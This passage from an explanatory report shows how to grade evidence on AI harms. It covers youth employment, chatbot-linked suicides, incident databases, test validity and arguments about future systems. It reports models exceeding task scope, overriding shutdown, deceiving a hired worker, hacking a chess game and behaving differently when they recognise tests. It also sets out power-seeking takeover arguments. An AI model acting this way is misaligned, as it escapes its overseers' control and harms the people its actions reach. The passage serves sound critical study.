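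The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. It over-represents large firms, and a national survey shows a difference of about 2 points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely in finance, information and professional services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found declining early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, so the Danish result is less of a refutation than it looks. The decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, a comparison that could not be made directly with the American data. Hiring, departures and total employment changed in much the same way whether or not a workplace encouraged chatbots.

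This is the best evidence against AI as the cause, but an employer that expects to need fewer juniors may stop hiring them before it adopts AI. The Danish comparison would then show no difference between adopters and other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. This is a realistic possibility, since French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed for the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones. Denmark's labour laws are less likely to explain why the two countries' results differ, because hiring and firing there cost about as little as in the United States.

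In an American study summarised by AI World, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used data on 62 million workers and found that junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that adopted AI. They identified adopters by their advertisements for staff to integrate AI, whereas the Danish researchers asked workers what their employers did. A firm that advertises for such staff is probably investing more heavily in AI than one that merely encourages chatbot use, so both results could be right.

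France and Canada fit this picture better than the table suggests. Young recruits are a small part of any workforce, so a firm can hire far fewer of them for years before its total headcount visibly shrinks. Mehdi and Frenette's finding that employment grew covers workers of all ages combined, and Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth was weaker among those under 30. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a newer Statistics Canada study, which found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That is the strongest sign from these four countries of a general hiring slump. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs than other jobs, though it measured the change from 2019, a period that includes the pandemic.

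Several governments and universities have reported something similar. According to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, the Irish government found that AI was affecting hiring more than existing jobs. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes the same pattern in Sweden, but attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. Hill would have counted this agreement as consistency, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The countries all went through the pandemic and the rise in interest rates at about the same time, so the studies could all be wrong for the same reason.

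A panel could reasonably grade the stream as follows. The evidence that young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind is strong for the American payroll sample and moderate for rich countries generally. The evidence that AI caused it is weak, because education and a general hiring slump remain serious alternative explanations and the studies of adopters disagree. The evidence on size is also weak, and 19 percent should not be cited as a measure of the jobs AI has destroyed. The claim "AI has reduced young people's employment in exposed occupations" therefore gets a weak grade overall. An economist who gives more weight to the pattern by age and type of use might argue for a moderate grade, and extending the Danish study to 2026 could settle the disagreement.

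### Deaths linked to chatbots

The employment studies contain millions of records but no identifiable victim, while the evidence on deaths linked to chatbots consists almost entirely of cases with named victims rather than statistics.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, citing months of his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI responded that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to help more than 100 times.

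A case report with full conversation records can show what a chatbot produced, in what order, and whether its safeguards failed. It can also reveal a danger nobody had thought to test for, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. But it cannot show whether a user who died would have survived without using the chatbot.

Some single cases provide stronger evidence. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and who arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained a huge amount of bromide, he recovered under treatment, and bromide poisoning is now so rare that coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The evidence that bromide caused his illness is therefore very strong, but the evidence linking it to ChatGPT is weaker because the doctors never saw his conversation.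 When they asked an older version a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide.

Suicide is common and has many causes. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. At the world average rate, there would be roughly 72,000 suicides a year among them even if the chatbot had no effect. Dozens of documented cases are therefore compatible with a chatbot that causes many deaths or with one that prevents more than it causes, especially since case reports don't record the suicides a chatbot prevents.

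Court cases can give researchers evidence they could not otherwise get, such as internal documents and sworn testimony. But a complaint gives one side's account, and many suits end before a court tests it. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died in February 2024. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused his death. A panel should not treat a settlement as proving or refuting the claim.

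Clinical research is only beginning to supply comparisons. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Clinicians had no duty to ask about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher, but without a comparison group the study can't rule out that some of the 38 would have deteriorated anyway. In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants, those who chose to use a chatbot most were lonelier at the end, but loneliness may have driven their heavy use. In a study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They were volunteers describing their own experience. Their accounts are weak evidence of benefit, just as a bereaved family's belief about the cause of a death is weak evidence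 of harm.

The grades differ considerably from those for employment. The deaths undoubtedly occurred. The evidence that a chatbot contributed to at least one of them is moderate, since the conversation records are detailed but other causes were present. Evidence on how often this happens is very weak, and a panel cannot say whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. Case reports are still enough to justify a closer look at a safeguard that visibly failed.

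### What incident databases leave out

Panels often use incident databases to estimate how common a harm is. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on news stories, while the OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from the press. Both are useful for finding cases, but neither was built to measure how often a harm occurs.

Reporting is mostly voluntary, and those best placed to report are often companies with reasons to keep quiet. Journalists then filter what remains, since they are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than a benefits algorithm in a small country, and about a death than a thousand wrongly refused loans. An entry can also cover harm to one person or to many. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials used a risk-scoring algorithm while wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of fraud, can appear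 as a single entry.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret without data on total use. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. If use of AI doubled over that year, incidents per use fell by about 22 percent (1.56 divided by 2 is 0.78). If use grew by 25 percent, incidents per use rose by about 25 percent. The database does not include the data needed to tell which happened, and growing press interest alone could have produced the increase.

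Harms also enter incident databases late. The public learned of Setzer's death eight months afterwards, when his mother sued. Some harms are never entered because they can't be tied to a specific time and place. A graduate who can't find work does not know whether AI was the reason, and no newspaper will report it. Even if AI were responsible for the whole employment gap in the American payroll data, an incident database might contain no record of it.

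Health officials in the United States face the same problems with vaccines and have a second system to deal with them. Anyone can report a suspected side effect, but nobody uses the reports to calculate how often side effects occur. In 1999, 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine were enough for officials to suspend its use. Researchers then confirmed the link by comparing affected infants with similar healthy ones, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine within months. AI has a way to report suspected harms but lacks this kind of follow-up study. Such studies would require developers to give researchers usage records that they could link to health or employment records, with consent and safeguards.

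### Harms that have never happened

If a risk counts only once harm has been documented, an unprecedented catastrophe won't count until it is too late to prevent, which is the problem Yampolskiy raised. Defenders of the rule reply that large disasters usually follow smaller ones, which people who study real failures carefully will notice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a related answer in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative when nobody yet knows whether its true size is zero, and they recommend research to reduce that uncertainty, along with measures that make society more resilient whether or not the risk is real. On this view, a frightening argument is a reason to collect evidence but is not itself a finding. Gebru and her co-authors would add that taking imagined disasters seriously draws attention away from people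 who are being harmed now.

The reply is persuasive for harms that range from minor to serious, such as fraud and wrongful arrests, because they start small and a society can learn from the early cases. The reply is much less persuasive where the first serious case might be irreversible, or where smaller earlier cases look harmless until a serious one has happened. Research and resilience also cost money, and a government that funds them because of an argument has already given that argument some weight.

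A panel can keep the strict rule within this stream and still avoid its worst consequence, which is treating an empty record as a sign of safety. The absence of recorded harm is informative only if the harm would have shown up by now. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for that case. If a system has gone through *n* independent uses without a particular harm, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A million well-monitored conversations without an injury would put the rate below three in a million. The calculation assumes that the next use resembles the earlier ones and that someone would have noticed the injury, so it doesn't apply to a more capable model or a harm that takes ten years to appear. In those cases, the entry in the evidence profile should read "no documented harm, and none expected in the records yet".

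## Grading test results

A test can produce evidence before anyone has been harmed. In 1970 Rolls-Royce engineers fired a dead chicken into the carbon-fibre fan of a new jet engine, the RB211, and the fan shattered. The fan had passed earlier tests, and the company had promised customers its weight savings. The engineers switched to titanium blades before the engine carried passengers.

Engineers trust tests because anyone who doubts the result can repeat them, and because a test can prove a confident designer wrong. Designers find a failed test much harder to dispute than an argument, which they can usually answer.

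Tests of AI systems can surprise their designers too. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. A freak event is unlikely to explain that many runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11 and 35 percent.

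This test itself caused some harm because AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. A panel could count the event as a documented harm or as a test result, but should not count it as both, because that would treat one event as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Matching the test to the claim

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and whether the two match. Some claims are about things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, while others are about abstractions such as intelligence, which testers can only infer.

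The main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65 percent of them right. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialist questions in science generally. Supporting that claim would require testing open-ended answers and other fields, such as medicine. A high score gives little support to the claim that the model can reason at a graduate level. A panel therefore has to grade a benchmark separately for each claim it is used to support.

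The brief distinguishes five kinds of validity, which a panel can use to find where a test fails to support a claim. The table uses them to assess how well the laboratory study in which a model copied weights to new servers supports the claim that agents could escape.

| Kind of validity | Question | The copying study as evidence of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Partly, since escape would also require steps that models of the time could not reliably complete |
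| Criterion | Does the result agree with an established standard? | Unknown, because nobody has a validated measure of the ability to escape |
| Construct | Does the test measure what it is supposed to measure? | Doubtful if the set-up invited the model to copy the files |
| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | Uncertain, since real operators differ in their security |
| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the result? | Readers may take "copied its weights" to mean "escaped" |

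A panel can use the lowest grade among the kinds relevant to its claim, as it does for documented harms. Under this rule, the study is strong evidence that the model could copy the files but weak evidence that it could escape. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring of GPQA subjective, so panel members will sometimes fill in such a table differently, but they will know which row they disagree about.

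The brief is mostly about companies that exaggerate what their models can do, but in risk assessment, underestimating a model is often more dangerous. A single success shows that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it did not do it with the tools and instructions it was given. Another team might get a better result from the same model a month later. A claim that a model is *unable* to do something harmful therefore needs much more testing than a claim that it is able to.

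### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a system goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that would be (1 − *p*)^300. It falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.0099, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The rule of thumb for harms that have never happened gives almost the same answer, since 3/300 is 0.01.

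A failure rate of 1 percent would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But 300 trials without a failure are not enough to distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in 200 uses. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue of AI tests. Suppose the testers wrote ten scenarios and ran each one 30 times. If the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, they have made only ten observations, and the upper limit is about 26 percent. A panel should ask how many different scenarios the testers used as well as how many runs they did.

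### When a model recognises the test

Even a correctly calculated limit applies only to uses that resemble the trials. Outside testing, a model may have longer conversations, new tools and users the testers did not anticipate.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, even without any intention to deceive. If training rewards good behaviour in settings that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well mainly in those settings. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in them, whatever it would do elsewhere. Then only the other 30 trials are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to almost 10 percent. If it recognises every trial, the clean result sets no limit.

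AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in their follow-up to the cyber test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one from awareness might not. Repeating the test would not settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict good results.

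In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than it believed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra raised a related doubt about alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. She noted that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game them.

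Evaluators can partly check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can compare its behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, and look for the same behaviour in records of ordinary use. Without such a check, a panel should grade a clean result as weak evidence at most about ordinary behaviour. It should discount bad results less, because a model that recognises a test will usually look better than it is. But a model that treats a scenario as fiction may behave worse in it than it would with real people.

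### Best performance and reliable performance

A model that passes a test once may fail it the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how often this happens on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and the prompts in each family are small variations on one task.

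The Google researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt. From those runs, they estimated how often a model would get at least one answer right if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times, and how often it would get all 16 right.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least 1 of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
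| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Reliability falls quickly when a model must answer correctly several times in a row. If a model gets a prompt right in five of six runs, its single-try score is 83 percent. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs avoid the wrong answer, so its score for four correct answers in a row is 33 percent. The score for a whole family is the product of four such scores.

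GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on single tries and got a perfect set of 16 tries 92.4 percent of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten a perfect set only about 70 percent of the time, but they clustered on particular prompts, which it got wrong almost every time. Errors also clustered across models. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the task. That version accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three versions together for only 11. A tester who ran only one of those three, even hundreds of times, would have missed the problem.

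The figure a panel needs depends on the claim. The model's best performance matters if the claim is that it could help a criminal who can check the answers and keep trying. For a claim that a hospital can rely on the model, or that a safeguard will hold, reliable performance matters more, because one failure can cause harm. A developer that reports only single-try accuracy gives the panel neither figure.

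Even the perfect scores in the table leave some uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues calculate that a model that succeeds on all 136 families could have a true success rate as low as 97.3 percent. Scores also depend on the settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 right in 67.6 percent of families when it used the most reasoning, but in only 35.3 percent when it used little. A grade for a test result should therefore specify the settings as well as the model.

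The benchmark cannot show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also cannot show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original prompts correctly, but they never attempted the variations or repeated a task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, which could have favoured Google. However, OpenAI's models took the top two places, and a check with a Claude model found that only 3 percent of the answers marked wrong were defensible. The results are strong evidence that leading models are inconsistent on tasks like these, but weak evidence of how reliable they are at ordinary work.

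### Experiments said to show scheming

Some of the most disputed tests concern "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Its authors work at AISI and take the risk seriously enough to want better evidence for it.

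The ape researchers had striking stories. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had counted how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. Nim's longest string of signs was a 16-sign plea for an orange, and when Terrace went through recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs.

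Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included a widely repeated story in which the model hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. The story is poor evidence of what the model would have done by itself, because a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing, and the prompts are not public.

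Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies lacked a suitable control condition. In one study, experimenters told a model to answer questions about hazardous subjects wrongly, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models can hide their abilities, but a model that was just following instructions would do the same. Other experimenters told models both to finish a set of problems and to allow a shutdown, and some models overrode the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless case, in which a model is supposed to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If models waver just as often in that case, the shutdown result may show only how they handle conflicting instructions.

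They object that researchers use loaded words such as "pretending" and "willing" for behaviour with simpler explanations. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, some of which may just have been bad moves. But OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, so the criticism does not invalidate the whole study. They apply the same criticism to "evaluation awareness". A model that can distinguish test transcripts from real ones may not be able to detect when it is being tested itself, just as software that recognises indoor photographs cannot detect whether its computer is indoors. Whether or not a model has this awareness, if signs of a test change its behaviour, the result is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

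Researchers who worry about scheming can reply that one good example is enough to show that something is possible. Summerfield and colleagues answer that nobody can tell a tendency from an accident without replication. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake. Both sides are right, because one well-documented case can show that a model *can* deceive, but only repeated trials with controls can show that it *tends* to.

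Another objection is that apes' abilities stayed much the same, while AI systems improve every few months. Summerfield and colleagues concede this, and accept that running a full set of controls may sometimes delay a study until it is of little use. But they reject the argument that high stakes justify accepting any kind of evidence, because the importance of an outcome should not change how researchers assess the evidence for it. This is a good rule for grading. The stakes matter later, when a panel decides how much evidence is enough to act on.

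Newer evidence addresses some of the criticism. In its test of Mythos 5, AISI counted cases in which the model went out of bounds instead of reporting an anecdote, and the behavior is harder to dismiss as role-play because it affected real people. But the count does not show why the model went out of bounds, and it covers only one kind of task, with some safeguards switched off. A panel could grade the evidence as strong for the claim that the model sometimes exceeded its task in that test, and weak for the claim that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

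When a test finding combines a model's behavior with an interpretation of it, a panel can ask for the two in separate sentences and grade each one. The first sentence says what the model did and how often, such as "The model overrode the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs." The second gives the interpretation, such as "The model wanted to survive."

### Two outside reviews of developers' evidence

Developers increasingly combine test results with arguments in a safety case or risk report. These documents can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a long chain of reasoning may depend on an untested premise. Outside reviewers examined two such documents in 2026.

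Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, and it used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four months of working time checking the argument, and they describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

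The reviewers found that several premises had weaker support than their labels implied. DeepMind labelled the need for situational awareness "expert consensus" and cited two sources, but the reviewers thought those sources showed only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees, with no threat modelling or examples.

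They offered two counterexamples to the claim about people under ordinary oversight. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident required anyone to hide anything. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's losses were below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, but because they were accidents, they do not show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose.

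Barrett and colleagues then graded the tests by asking whether the results would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. They did not assign numbers to the grades because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been highly subjective.

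The review has limits too. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was unsafe. This approach counters a developer's bias but may introduce the opposite bias. They also held the safety case to the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had meant it as research. They praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

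The second document was Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For this report, the company gave outsiders more access to confidential evidence than DeepMind had given Barrett's team. In one section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its reasons included that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic had previously called the risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

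In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

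Their most serious doubt was whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose a safe model passes an assessment 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one 90 percent of the time. After a pass, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 51 percent confident that the model is safe. If a dangerous model would pass only 10 percent of the time, the same result should raise their confidence to 90 percent.

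A panel that relied on this review could give a moderate grade to the claim that the July models posed a low risk, and a weak grade to the claim that they were well aligned. The evidence profile should name the models that the first grade covers, and that grade should lapse when Anthropic begins to use a substantially more capable model. The company is trying to make its models more capable, and it warned that the relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

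## Grading arguments about systems not yet built

Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but governments have to prepare for such models because laws take years to pass. A panel therefore has to decide how to treat arguments about future models.

One reason to admit arguments about future systems is that, as Yampolskiy noted, the first observation of some harms would come too late. For example, a developer who releases a model's weights cannot take them back if the model proves dangerous. Another reason is that experts who reject such arguments already rely on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Every forecast from data depends on this assumption, and the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that data cannot prove it. In most fields the assumption is safe enough to ignore. In AI, each model may differ a lot from the one before, so anyone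 who argues that the risk is low because there has been no serious harm should also have to defend the assumption that future models will resemble past ones.

Even prominent sceptics accept some arguments about events nobody has seen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture.

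A panel can admit an argument without believing it. A 2026 post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence cites Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. But in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they did not, partly because new crop varieties raised harvests. Both men reasoned about conditions that did not exist yet, so a panel needs a way to tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones.

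### How to grade an argument

To grade an argument, a panel can state the premises, check that the conclusion follows, find independent support for each premise, look for predictions that could turn out false, and then compare the argument with competing arguments.

The argument about global warming is an example. Its premises are that carbon dioxide traps heat, that burning fuel adds it to the air faster than nature removes it, and that nothing else cancels the effect. The conclusion does not follow without the last premise, which is the kind people tend to leave unstated. The other two have independent support, one from laboratory measurements made in the 1850s and the other from air samples collected since the 1950s. The argument also yields a risky prediction, that the upper atmosphere will cool while the surface warms. This has happened, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

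An argument deserves a strong grade if every premise has independent support and the argument has passed a test that its main rival failed. It deserves a moderate grade if its premises have good support but nobody has tested its predictions. It deserves a weak grade if any necessary premise rests on intuition or analogy alone. A weak grade means the panel has little basis for an estimate, not that it thinks the conclusion is unlikely.

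### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made the first step easy by stating his premises and giving each a probability. The report, which he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking; make and carry out plans; and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

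Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The last two columns show the results of applying the grading procedure to the evidence available in late 2026.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Tests or incidents that bear on it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Tests of agents, and AI solutions to open problems in mathematics | Strong for skill and planning, moderate for understanding of power |
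| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Companies already sell agents | Strong |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | Tests in which models exceeded their instructions | Weak |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, on a far smaller scale | Weak |
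| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | None directly | Weak |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None, since this is largely a value judgement | Not graded |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5 percent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all the premises. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he revised only the total, so readers can't tell which premises he now thought were more likely.

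The evidence for the first two premises has changed most. As Planned Obsolescence notes, people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop, and all of this has now happened. If a panel treats both premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, the product is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 percent. This is double his original estimate, with no change in how hard anyone thinks AI is to control. The other figures might need to change too, because Carlsmith counted on up to fifty years for researchers to make progress on controlling AI systems' objectives, and they will have had much less if such systems arrive this decade.

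The third premise is harder to test because it compares two kinds of difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task, showed that training had not removed such behaviour, but not how hard it would have been to build an equally useful model that kept to its task. Experiments said to show scheming have the same limitation, in addition to their problems with controls.

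Narrower premises would make arguments about systems not yet built easier to grade. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's argument as a set of related claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Researchers can test each new model for this knowledge.

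The break-in at Hugging Face supports the fourth premise because it showed that agents can take access nobody gave them. It also weakens the premise because it served as a warning, and one of Carlsmith's three main reasons for doubting the premise was that people would see smaller failures first and respond to them. The incident makes a trillion-dollar failure less likely if developers fix what caused it, and more likely if they don't.

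The main rival to the fifth premise, which Carlsmith himself describes, is that people might respond to each failure by recalling dangerous products, passing laws and signing international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors. If this works, a given kind of failure should become rarer after people discover it, even as models improve. If it does not, similar failures should recur and do more damage. This test can only partly check Carlsmith's argument, because he allows that a misaligned system might behave well for years until seizing power was worth the risk, so years of good behaviour would fit either view.

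Sceptics also need predictions that could fail. Their best-known alternative is Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology, though they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 60 percent chance to an outcome that the two had said was at least a decade away. It would occur if an AI scored better than leading forecasting platforms on a representative set of questions. A wager like this tests the sceptics' view of AI progress, but not their view that people will stay in control.

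Carlsmith's argument gets a weak grade overall under the rule that an argument is graded no higher than its weakest necessary premise. The evidence profile should also show the strong grades for the first two premises, because in 2021 a reader could reject the argument by doubting that the systems it describes would exist, and that is now much harder.

### Problems with multiplying the probabilities

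Carlsmith warned that his method, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises, may understate the risk. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower total. Someone who never goes above 95 percent can give at most 74 percent to an argument with six premises and 54 percent to one with twelve, even if both describe the same events. The product is also a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, since catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

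Leaving the argument undivided is also risky, because people answering a single question can overlook how many things must go wrong. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was a poor test, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points more than doubles the product, from 5 to 12 percent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

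Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects that an average misleads when the uncertainty is this wide. An average risk of 10 percent could mean a nine-in-ten chance that the true risk is 1 percent and a one-in-ten chance that it is 91 percent. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, and thinks the true figure is more likely than not below 3 percent. The average still matters to a government that must act before it can find out the true risk. But a lopsided spread is a good reason to fund research that could show whether that risk is high or low.

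### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use probability estimates of extinction caused by AI at all. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but no past event resembles it. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and governance. The third is to point to a good record on other forecasts.

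A good forecasting record cannot show whether someone's estimate of a very rare event is far too high. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster might rate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times too high. The error affects so few questions, and changes the score so little on each, that a referee would need about a hundred million forecasts to detect it with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

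Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how widely estimates differ. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median for "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on other questions, was 0.38 percent. Months of discussion and payments for persuading others changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the numbers mostly reflect how worried the participants already were, and that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

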